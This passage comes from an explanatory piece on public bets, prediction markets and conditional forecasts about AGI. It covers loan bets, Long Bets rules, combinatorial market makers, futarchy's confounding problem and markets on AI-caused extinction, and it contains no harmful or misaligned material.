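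Several other public bets on AI pay nothing until they settle. One is between Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if in any year up to 2044 the world economy is at least four times as large as in 2024, or at most half as large. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation, and the financial stakes are void if either man dies or becomes incapacitated. Caplan judges the outcome, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that the economy reached either threshold.

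Karnofsky stakes $1,000 to win $5,000, so he seems to break even at a 17 percent chance. But ordinary growth of 3 percent a year would make the world 1.8 times as rich by 2044. If a dollar's usefulness halves whenever incomes double, a dollar in a world four times as rich as today's is worth about 45 percent as much as a dollar after ordinary growth. If Karnofsky could win only through fast growth, his break-even chance would be 31 percent. The possibility of winning through an economic collapse would lower that figure, since dollars would be more useful to him then, if Caplan could still pay.

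*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a much larger bet, made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person will rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it, $200,000 of it from Ho. At these four-to-one odds, the believers break even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent.

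These terms deal with the value of money differently. The believers win as soon as official statistics show one year of fast growth. Americans would then be only about 15 percent richer than at the previous peak, so the prize would probably still be useful. If MacAskill wins, the money goes to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might need it most at that moment. To keep AI from confusing the result, the bettors count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

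Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would progress more slowly, with a deadline at the end of 2025 that has now passed. They would win if no more than one of a list of feats had happened by then. The feats included a robot that could unload a dishwasher at nearly human speed without breaking anything. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that they would very likely lose because his timelines "were simply too long". The bet's short deadline and checkable terms led him to admit a mistake in public years before a bet running to 2044 could prompt a similar admission.

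### Whether the believer will pay

A doubter in a loan bet must also consider the chance, s, that the believer pays what she owes. He needs s × Y to exceed XR. The donor in Colbourn's 2024 bet did this calculation. Shares returning 5 percent a year would have turned his €10,000 into about €12,000 by the end of 2027, so he needed to recover 60 percent of the €20,000 on average. He expected to recover about 90 percent.

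The believer's own view makes default more likely. Someone who is nearly certain that the world will end within four years has little reason to save for the repayment or to protect her reputation beyond then. A believer with milder views is a safer borrower but will promise to repay less.

Guaranteeing the payment can defeat the purpose of the bet. If a believer put €20,000 in escrow to receive €10,000, she would have less to spend than without the bet. Pledging a house would work better because she could keep living in it. Colbourn, who had offered to bet up to $250,000, considered this but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. Self-enforcing crypto loans would have required collateral worth far more than he owed, in case its value fell. The 2024 bet relies mainly on his reputation.

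jefftk, in *Long Term Bets*, describes how one frequent bettor handles this. He makes most of his bets by email with people he trusts. For larger sums or less trust, both sides can put money in a joint investment account, which protects the winner better but locks up the money.

In the bet on explosive growth, neither side put any money aside, so waiting costs them nothing, but each side has to rely on the other's word. If the growth comes in 2033, Ho will owe Albanie and Cohen $100,000 each, plus inflation, under what the terms call an honor commitment. The bettors will choose a neutral arbiter only if a dispute arises.

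### Borrowing from a bank instead

Caplan thinks believers should borrow heavily. In *AGI Doom AMA*, he suggests that they max out their credit cards, and in 2026 he wrote that he had never met a believer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years.

The same break-even formula gives the probability of doom above which borrowing is worthwhile. Suppose a loan costs 10 percent a year after inflation, and a believer could otherwise earn 2 percent on her money. Over four years, she gains by borrowing only if she thinks the world has more than a 26 percent chance of ending by then. With a credit card that costs 20 percent a year after inflation, the threshold is about 48 percent, slightly higher than for Caplan's own 2026 bet. If she is wrong, she has to live on less while she repays, which may hurt her more than the extra spending pleased her. So the lack of borrowing is evidence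 against the claim that many people think doom is likely within four years, but someone who gives it a 10 percent chance has no reason to borrow at these rates.

Critics told Colbourn that he could have done better with a loan. At 10 percent interest, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,000 by the end of 2027, well below the €20,000 plus inflation he promised. He replied that a bank had refused him a mortgage because he had no steady income, and that crypto-backed loans at around 10 percent carried the risk of a forced sale. But his main reasons for the bet were to show how serious he was and to fund PauseAI while he thought it could still make a difference.

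Doubters also bet to get attention. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), deBoer publicly offered a three-year bet to Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. DeBoer wrote in the subtitle that this is the only way to get anyone to take scepticism seriously.

Believers could also use the stock market. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked why they don't sell shares short, which means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Like the YES holder, the short seller benefits only if prices fall while she can still spend the money. Strange Loop Canon, a blog, gives two common replies from believers. Some say they did act, by buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and got rich. Others say nobody can trade on something so unpredictable. Nvidia's shares can rise long before AGI arrives, so a believer can spend the profit in time.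 But buying them is a bet on AI succeeding, and the price doesn't distinguish AGI that kills everyone from AGI that makes everyone rich.

If many people expected either outcome, they would also save less and borrow more, which would push up interest rates. This argument seems harder for believers to answer. Shapira, a podcaster who expects disaster, titled one chapter of the October 2026 episode *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

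### Long Bets and the Turing test wager

Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation, solves the problem of trust by collecting both stakes at the start. In its first bet, from 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil 2002), Kapor argues that a machine without a body or human experience couldn't fool a smart judge. Kurzweil replies that hardware and knowledge of the brain are improving exponentially. The $20,000 in stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

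The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* requires at least $200 from each side and a term of at least two years. Odds are always even, and publishing a prediction costs $50. The stakes count as donations to the foundation, so bettors can deduct them from their taxes at once. The foundation invests the money in a mutual fund and keeps half of the growth. The other half goes to the winner's charity along with the stakes, although the foundation can't legally guarantee this. The foundation decides who won if the bettors disagree or one has died.

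In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern guesses that a bettor's money grows by 3 percent a year after the foundation takes its cut, while stocks return 7 percent. At those rates, a bettor who wants to give as much as possible to charity must be at least 54 percent sure of winning a two-year bet and 73 percent sure of winning a ten-year one. Beyond eighteen years, investing in stocks would raise more for charity even if the bettor were certain to win. Over the 27 years of the Turing test bet, $10,000 put into stocks in 2002 would grow to about $62,000, while the winner's charity would get about $44,000.

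These figures depend on how the fund performs and how the foundation takes its half. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (jefftk, 2019) compares Long Bets with a donor-advised fund, an account that invests donations until the donor chooses a charity. If both earned 7 percent and the foundation took half of the total growth at the end, a bettor would need to be 66 percent sure of winning for a ten-year bet and 86 percent sure for a 27-year bet.

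In February 2017, Gwern counted only 29 bets registered on Long Bets, 20 of them still open. Most of the money was in Warren Buffett's bet that an index fund would beat hedge funds. The other open bets held $41,800 in total, nearly half of it from Kapor and Kurzweil. Buffett hadn't let Long Bets hold the money, and the original $640,000 went into a Treasury bond and later into shares of his own company. Gwern blames the low activity on the even odds, the poor return on stakes and a neglected website, and recommends winding the site down. In a comment on *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, the programmer who wrote the site's original software accepts the arithmetic but says that bettors want to state a prediction clearly and be held to it, and that nobody makes a Long Bet to raise money for charity.

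*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the detailed rules of the Turing test bet. A committee with one member for each bettor, and a third chosen by those two, picks three judges and three human competitors. In each trial, every judge chats by text for two hours with the computer and two hours with each of the three people, and a session has at least three trials. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human and its median rank for humanness is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

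But the rules could delay settlement for years after a machine is able to pass. Anyone who calls for a session before the final one in 2029 has to raise the money for it, and the foundation needn't hold more than two of these early sessions. In 2014, Kurzweil rejected reports that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test and said he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

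Long Bets is of little use to someone who expects AGI to end the world, because she has to put up her money decades in advance and her charity gets it only after the event.

### Whether private bets yield a price

The break-even chances of these bets look like forecasts, but they come from very different events and terms.

| Believer and doubter | Doubter's stake | Believer's stake | Deadline | Believer's break-even chance |
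|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Kapor, 2002 | $10,000 | $10,000 | End of 2029 | 50% |
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | $100, paid at once | $200 | Start of 2030 | 35% |
| Colbourn and a donor, 2024 | €10,000, paid at once | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 46% |
| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | $250, paid at once | $500 | Start of 2030 | 46% |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | $5,000 | $1,000 | End of 2044 | 17% |
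| MacAskill and others, Moll and Ho, 2026 | $240,000 | $60,000 | End of 2033 | 20% |

*Loan bets assume a return of 2 percent a year after inflation. The other rows ignore returns on stakes and assume that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins.*

A bet's terms also stay fixed when opinion changes. Kapor and Kurzweil are still betting at even odds, as Long Bets requires. By September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass the test in their bet. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 60 percent. Manifold's market pays only if the Long Now Foundation declares Kurzweil the winner, so some of the gap between the two forecasts may come from doubt that anyone will run the test in time.

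The terms of the loan bets were also not set by competition. Yudkowsky, the donor and Caplan all agreed to a doubling, whether the wait was thirteen years or less than four. After Colbourn's 2024 bet became public, several people offered to bet against him as doubters, one of them for a six-figure sum, but hardly anyone offered to join him as a believer. He could therefore probably have found a lender while promising less than double. The 46 percent is the belief at which he would break even on the terms he accepted, and competition would probably have produced a lower figure.

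Someone could list offers side by side so that believers could take the cheapest one. But YES shares on an exchange are interchangeable because collateral backs them all, while the value of a promise to repay depends on who makes it. Suppose a believer's promise to pay an inflation-adjusted $100 in four years, unless AGI comes first, sells for $50 today, and savings return 2 percent a year after inflation. Buyers who expect money to keep its value after AGI might think that the believer is sure to pay and that AGI has a 46 percent chance of coming first. Or they might think that AGI has no chance of coming first and that the believer has a 46 percent chance of defaulting.

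## Conditional contracts linking AGI to risk and policy

A conditional contract is a bet on one event that counts only if another occurs. It can show what traders expect to happen after AGI arrives, which a price for "AGI before 2030" doesn't. Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2035 if AGI arrives before 2030, and YES costs 30 cents. If AGI arrives in time, the contract settles like any other. If it doesn't, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the stakes. A trader who thinks early AGI would bring a 40 percent chance of catastrophe should buy YES, even if she doubts that AGI will come early.

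### Building the same bet from ordinary shares

An exchange can get the same answer without refunds by selling four shares, one for each combination of the two events.

| Pays $1 if | Price |
|---|---|
| AGI before 2030, and a catastrophe | 6¢ |
| AGI before 2030, no catastrophe | 14¢ |
| No AGI before 2030, but a catastrophe | 2¢ |
| Neither | 78¢ |

The first two prices add up to a 20 percent chance of early AGI. Writing A for early AGI and B for the catastrophe,

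P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

which is 6/20, or 30 percent. Without early AGI the chance is 2/80, or 2.5 percent.

A trader can rebuild the refunded bet from these shares. She buys one share of the first kind for 6 cents and 0.3 of a share of each of the last two, which together cost 24 cents. If AGI comes early, she gets a dollar or nothing, depending on whether there is a catastrophe. If it doesn't, one of her 0.3 shares pays back the 30 cents she spent.

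Bailey (2025) argues in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* that the four shares are better because refunds keep traders from withdrawing their profits. Suppose a trader spends $30 on 100 refunded shares, and the price then rises from 30 to 45 cents. If she sells, she makes $15, but the exchange can't let her withdraw it because it has to undo both trades if AGI doesn't arrive. With the four shares, she can sell everything for $33. Her $3 profit is the value of a 20 percent chance of $15. Alternatively, she can withdraw her $30 and keep 15 shares in early AGI.

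The four shares also let people trade on the condition itself. Bailey warns that traders may abandon the shares tied to a condition that looks unlikely.

### Small errors and long waits

Dividing one price by another to get a conditional probability magnifies pricing errors when the condition is improbable. Suppose early AGI has a 5 percent chance, and a share that pays $1 if both early AGI and a catastrophe occur should cost 1.5 cents. The implied chance of catastrophe given early AGI is then 30 percent. If the share costs 2.5 cents instead, the estimate rises to 50 percent, and at half a cent it falls to 10 percent, so each cent of error moves it by 20 percentage points.

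Pricing errors in markets that resolve years from now can be much larger than a cent. If a bet ties up money for five years that could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, a trader who thinks the joint share is worth 1.5 cents won't bet against it until its price exceeds 19 cents.

The refunded contract avoids the division but makes the wait worse. Call the chance of the condition a, the trader's estimate of the outcome given the condition q, and the price c. She gains or loses only if the condition occurs, so her expected gain on a YES share is a(q − c). Her stake, c, is tied up in every case. If a dollar elsewhere grows to R by settlement, she buys only if

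a(q − c) > c(R − 1)

The same reasoning for NO gives a no-trade band with a width of

(R − 1) / (R − 1 + a)

| Chance of the condition | Prices left alone, no interest | Prices left alone, 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 41% to 59% | 49% to 51% |
| 50% | 35% to 65% | 48% to 52% |
| 20% | 24% to 76% | 45% to 55% |
| 5% | 9% to 91% | 34% to 66% |

*A trader who believes 50 percent. Five years until settlement or refund, 4 percent available elsewhere, no fees.*

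If a conditional contract pays no interest and its condition has a 5 percent chance of being met, almost any price can persist. Paying interest nearly eliminates the range of prices that can persist for an ordinary five-year contract, but leaves a 33-point range for the conditional one.

### One market maker for many linked events

A combinatorial market extends the four-share idea to many events at once. The logarithmic market maker described earlier can run one, using a separate term in its cost formula for each combination of outcomes. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations. With b at 1,000, the sponsor can lose at most $6,931, the same as her maximum loss from subsidising ten separate markets at that b.

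In return, all prices are consistent with each other. If someone buys shares that pay on early AGI, the market maker raises the price of every combination that includes early AGI by the same proportion. This raises the chance of early AGI but leaves the chance of catastrophe given early AGI unchanged, so a trader who knows about AI timelines but nothing about AI risk doesn't change the risk estimate.

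The number of possible combinations of outcomes doubles with each yes-or-no event, so thirty events have more than a billion. Software can't simply keep a price for every combination, so a large market needs shortcuts or limits on what people can bet on.

A small Manifold market without a common market maker is on whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, given various earlier events. The conditions come in opposite pairs, so the overall chance of that outcome has to lie between the two prices in each pair.

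| If this happens | Extinction if it does | Extinction if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe before 2050 with an insufficient response | 66% | 4% |
| An AI is shut down for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| AI takes away many people's rights in some country before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |

The pair of contracts on seeking power implies an overall chance of at least 13 percent, and the pair on revenue implies at most 13 percent. Both can be right only if the chance is exactly 13 percent, revenue is certain to keep doubling and nobody will ever shut down such an AI. A combinatorial market maker could never show this set of prices. Nobody fixed them, probably because Manifold showed only two traders and 230 mana of volume in a market that closes in 2100.

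Some Manifold traders use software to do part of a market maker's work. In the discussion under Bailey's post, one trader describes a bot that buys complete sets of outcomes whenever they cost less than their guaranteed payout. Another asks whether someone can profit from knowing only that one option is better than another. Bailey answers that such a trader can't be sure of a profit, but can expect one if she trusts the market's prices for the options themselves.

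Suppose the market puts the chance that AGI arrives at 20 percent before 2030 and 40 percent in the 2030s, and the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent in both cases. A trader thinks catastrophe is 10 percentage points more likely with early AGI than with late AGI, but she doesn't know how likely it is in either case. She buys 5 YES shares on catastrophe given early AGI and 2.5 NO shares on catastrophe given late AGI, and each purchase is refunded if its condition isn't met. The market puts late AGI at twice the probability of early AGI, so buying half as many shares on it gives the two bets equal weight. She expects to gain 10 cents whatever the true level of risk.

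### What people have asked about AGI

Metaculus has the largest set of conditional questions, and nobody stakes money on them. Its series *Five Years After AGI* (2024) has 33 questions. Forecasters assume that AGI arrives and, unless a question states otherwise, that it doesn't cause human extinction, so most of the series covers only worlds in which people survive.

| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Forecasters |
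|---|---|---|
| Humans are extinct | 1% | 168 |
| A universal basic income exists | 25% | 181 |
| An AI company has had to share out huge profits under a "windfall clause" | 1% | 41 |
| World economic growth, yearly | 7.4% | 35 |
| Share of Americans with a job | 39.7% | 28 |

*Median or probability shown by Metaculus in 2026. The basic income figure comes from Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?**

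World growth of 7.4 percent would be more than double the usual rate, and about 60 percent of Americans now have a job. These forecasters therefore expect an enormous economic change, but few of them think a company will have had to share its profits under such a clause by then.

The 1 percent for extinction is hard to reconcile with Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), which showed a 50 percent risk if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28 percent for the 2030s and 16 percent for the 2040s and 2050s. Metaculus labelled the column of figures "My Prediction", so they may not be the community's. "Existential risk" also covers more than extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control, and can take more than five years to unfold. Forecasters also can't collect points for correctly predicting extinction.

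Manifold's conditional markets are much smaller, except for *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where traders bet on the reason for that outcome. "Okay" means that nobody alive suffers death or another awful fate and that the future achieves at least 20 percent of its potential value. The market had 559 traders and 360,000 mana of volume at one count, and 593 traders and 370,000 mana at another. Between these counts, the price of the answer that AI develops gradually enough for people to learn from their mistakes rose from 8 to 18 percent.

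The market closes in 2200, so few of its traders can expect a payout. One trader offered to buy out Krantz's position and advised him to put the mana into questions that "resolve sooner". Krantz preferred to keep his position, replying that survival mattered more to him than winning bets. In a version where users write the answers, a "truth economy", which Krantz proposed, led with 15 percent, followed by "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz".

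The smaller markets contain plain errors. Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI*, which had 28 traders and 1,207 mana of volume, refunds bets on nearly all its answers if no AGI has passed its test by March 2050. It gave an 89 percent chance that a US company will develop the first AGI, 34 percent for a Chinese company and 32 percent for one from the EU. Six answers, including one that the first AGI is GPT-6, stood at 50 percent, probably because few people had bet on them. Manifold's *Which UBI policy will be adopted after mass unemployment due to AI?* had 19 traders, and the probabilities of its four answers added up to 165 percent, although only one can be right.

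Some market creators allow for refunds even when the condition is met. In Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster*, traders bet on the main cause and get their stakes back if authoritative sources reach no clear consensus. Experts rarely agree on a single cause of a complicated event, so traders should expect a refund even if the disaster happens.

### Conditional trees

Surveys can collect conditional probabilities without locking up anyone's money or dividing one price by another. The interviews by McCaslin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, did this for the risk of human extinction from AI.

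Each interview took about an hour. The expert first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. She then named events that would change her mind and that she thought at least 10 percent likely, usually one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. For each event, she gave a new probability assuming it had happened. These answers formed a tree in which each branch is a conditional forecast. Experts could win $1,000 if a question based on their interview was among the most informative.

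The most informative question from the interviews, about an AI catastrophe with an inadequate response by 2050, scored 6.3 percent of the highest possible value of information. Its answer would remove only about that share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The second-best question, which scored 3.6 percent, asked whether AI would deprive people of basic rights by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for over a year.

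The sample limits what can be concluded from the numbers. The researchers found experts through their funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10 percent. The eight sceptical superforecasters who rated the questions spent no more than a minute on each. Experts found questions about whether AI would share human goals the most informative, while superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. It is unclear from the study whether this difference comes from the two groups' training or from their different views of the risk.

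*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similar split in a second study by the same institute. Theoretical arguments did little to persuade the sceptics, but demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that people who disagree about AI often think in terms of different events. A list of conditions that seems complete to one side may leave out what matters most to the other.

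### Why a conditional price is not an effect

The Metaculus figures on early and late AGI do not show that delaying AGI from the late 2020s to the 2040s would cut the risk from 50 to 16 percent. AGI might arrive early because companies are racing and governments are doing little, and those conditions could make it dangerous whatever the date. Slowing the research would delay AGI without necessarily changing those conditions.

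In decision markets, people choose a policy by comparing conditional prices. Futarchy is Robin Hanson's proposal to govern that way. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that a conditional price is the chance of an outcome when we learn that a policy has been adopted, which can differ from its chance when someone imposes the policy. Dynomight compares the problem to studies of vitamin D. People with high levels are much less likely to die in a given year, but mostly because they are richer, thinner and healthier to begin with. Dynomight credits the first fully general version of the argument to a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

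Suppose a government may ban training larger AI models, and a ban would halve the risk of catastrophe in any circumstances. Nobody yet knows whether AI will be dangerous or manageable, but the government is more likely to impose the ban if AI is dangerous.

| | Chance | Chance of a ban | Catastrophe with a ban | Catastrophe without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 30% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
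| AI is manageable | 70% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

A perfectly accurate market would show a 16.9 percent chance of catastrophe if the government bans training and 7.8 percent if it doesn't. Yet a ban would halve the risk, from 13.4 percent if the government ruled one out to 6.7 percent if it imposed one regardless of the danger. A minister who read the market prices as effects would think that a ban doubles the risk.

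The market could also mislead if the government promised to follow it. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. The organiser flips only the coin whose contract costs more, and refunds bets on the other. A trader should pay more for B, even though A is more likely to land heads. If B is the tails coin, other traders will find out, its price will fall and she will get her money back. Similarly, contracts on a treaty that will either work completely or fail would be overpriced compared with contracts on a treaty with modest, predictable benefits.

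Bailey ran the coin experiment with real traders. As Dynomight had predicted, they bid B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads.

### Repairs and the reply from Hanson

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result but argues that the bias arises when new information comes out after traders set a price and the decision depends on that information. In Bailey's experiment, the organiser revealed the nature of coin B a day before the market closed, and the prices were correct by the close. Hanson proposes letting people trade who have inside knowledge of the decision, and announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand so that no new information can come out in between.

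If nobody knows when the decision will come, he suggests holding a market just before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options. A government could hold one in every parliamentary session to forecast what would happen if it banned training now, ruled out a ban or put off the choice.

He also holds that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind of conditional estimate, and that decisions should be based on the most profitable one. Under Dynomight's post, a commenter adds that the refund distorts prices only while an option looks unlikely to win. Once a trader's own bid could cause the organiser to choose coin B, she can't count on getting her money back. On this view the market may still pick the best option even though the other prices are wrong. Dynomight isn't persuaded, but would like to see more conditional markets, provided people treat the prices like observational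 statistics.

Hanson's remedies fit AI policy less well than they fit a company that makes a decision on a fixed date and knows the result within months. Officials may have secret test results that they can't legally trade on. Even just before the vote, traders would have to forecast a catastrophe years away, and the long wait distorts prices.

In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggested another fix: betting on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. By then, traders should know whether AI is dangerous. In the example above, the price of catastrophe given a ban will be 20 percent if AI is dangerous and 1 percent if it is manageable, so traders today should expect an average of 6.7 percent. The same calculation without a ban gives 13.4 percent, and comparing the two shows the ban's true effect. These contracts also pay out whether or not the ban passes,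 which removes the problem of small expected gains. But they depend on the first set of markets being liquid on the eve of the decision. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that they also fail if the government acts on something traders don't know.

An exchange can also condition on more variables. If a serious AI accident before the vote is a reliable sign of danger, the exchange could list four contracts, one for each combination of ban or no ban and accident or no accident. Each comparison of a ban with no ban would then be between similar worlds. But each condition would be less likely to occur. The chance that AI is manageable and a ban passes is only 3.5 percent, so a one-cent error in a joint price would shift the estimate by 29 points, while the effect being measured is one point. The accident may also not capture everything that makes a ban more likely.

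Both sides agree that randomising the decision solves the problem completely. Suppose a lottery decides the policy in one case out of a hundred, and bets count only in that case. Traders learn nothing about the state of the world from the lottery's outcome, so the prices reflect the policy's effects. If the draw takes place as soon as trading closes, traders get their money back at once 99 times out of 100, so they rarely face the usual wait. The expected reward for careful research also falls to a hundredth, but a sponsor can offer a hundred times the subsidy, which she will rarely have to pay.

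Governments are unlikely to decide by lottery whether to ban AI training. An AI company might randomise a smaller decision, such as which of two safety checks it uses for a minor release, but the results would provide little evidence about AGI.

### Share prices and interest rates

A contract could also link AGI to asset prices, which anyone can look up. For example, it could pay the value of a stock index at the end of 2030 if AGI has arrived by then, and refund the buyer otherwise. No exchange appears to list such a contract.

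The contract with stakes held in fund shares, described in the section on interest, gives the same information without a refund. In that example, the dollar market showed a 20 percent chance of AGI and the fund-share market showed 33 percent, or odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 2. The second odds are twice the first, which means the fund would be worth twice as much with AGI as without it.

This method works even if traders think money will matter less after AGI, because that belief lowers the odds in both markets by the same factor. However, both markets must be active, and no-trade bands in either would distort the ratio.

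Interest rates could be used to forecast AGI if people knew how AGI would affect them. Suppose traders expect government bonds to yield 6 percent after inflation if AGI arrives by 2030 and 2 percent if it doesn't. If they expect a yield of 2.8 percent on average, the implied chance of AGI by 2030 is 0.8/4, or 20 percent. If the yield with AGI would be only 4 percent, the same 2.8 implies 40 percent. A contract on yields that applies only if AGI arrives could provide an estimate of the yield in that case. The bond market would provide the average, and bondholders earn interest while they wait. But yields also respond to government borrowing and inflation, so a small error in the estimated yield without AGI would greatly change the result.

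The dispute over whether conditional prices show causal effects also applies to markets on asset prices. Dynomight's example is a pair of markets on Tesla's share price with and without Elon Musk as chief executive. A low price in the market where the board fires him may only mean that boards fire people when the company is in trouble. Similarly, Nvidia's expected share price given an AGI announcement by OpenAI might be high because OpenAI would choose to announce it during a boom.

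Some crypto projects already use conditional prices of their own tokens to decide on proposals. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer can raise the token's price conditional on the proposal passing, without making the project more valuable. The defences it proposes need human reviewers. A company that used such a market to decide when to announce AGI would face the same risk from any employee or investor who would gain from the announcement.

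### Outcomes that nobody can collect on

Adding a condition doesn't fix the incentives in contracts on human extinction. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that nobody can collect on YES, so traders still have a reason to bet on NO whatever they believe. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* compares the prices of such markets on Manifold to opinion polls, and adds that NO is also unattractive when other bets pay more per year.

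The condition makes this second problem worse. A list of related markets on Manifold showed ["Doom if AGI by 2040?"](#) at 45 percent, apparently in late 2025.

Suppose a market on whether AGI will lead to doom refunds stakes if AGI doesn't arrive within fourteen years. Suppose also that AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving by then. A trader who got no loans and could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere would bet on NO only if YES cost more than about 48 percent, even though she is sure to win if AGI arrives and she survives to collect. A price of 45 percent would therefore not reflect her beliefs about doom. Manifold's daily loan of 1 percent of her stake would lower her threshold to about 2 percent, but a trader with the same loan whose other mana bets return 20 percent a year would still not bet on NO if YES cost less than about 43 percent.

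One way around this is to bet on a disaster that leaves people alive to be paid. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5 percent with seven traders. A commenter objected that in most worlds where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, and that Manifold could settle the question in few of them. The price therefore understates the risk by leaving out the worst cases. If a survivable disaster has a 1 percent chance and extinction 10 percent, the true chance of the event is 11 percent. But traders can collect only in the 90 percent of worlds without extinction, and YES wins in one in ninety of those, so a trader who cares only about the payout would value a $1 YES contract at about 1.1 cents.

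Contracts can also pay out based on experts' estimates of the risk. Once an AI is better at AI research than the average human researcher, one market settles on AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of doom. Its 16 traders gave a 68 percent chance that the median would be above 10 percent and an 8 percent chance that it would be above 50 percent. The market closes in 2101.

Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* settles based on the next survey of AI experts, which asks them to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point and then to rate the likely results. Because the condition is part of the survey question, the market needs no refund and traders' stakes aren't tied up until AGI arrives. At one point its 29 traders gave a 64 percent chance that the median expert would put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above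 5 percent, the figure from the 2022 survey.
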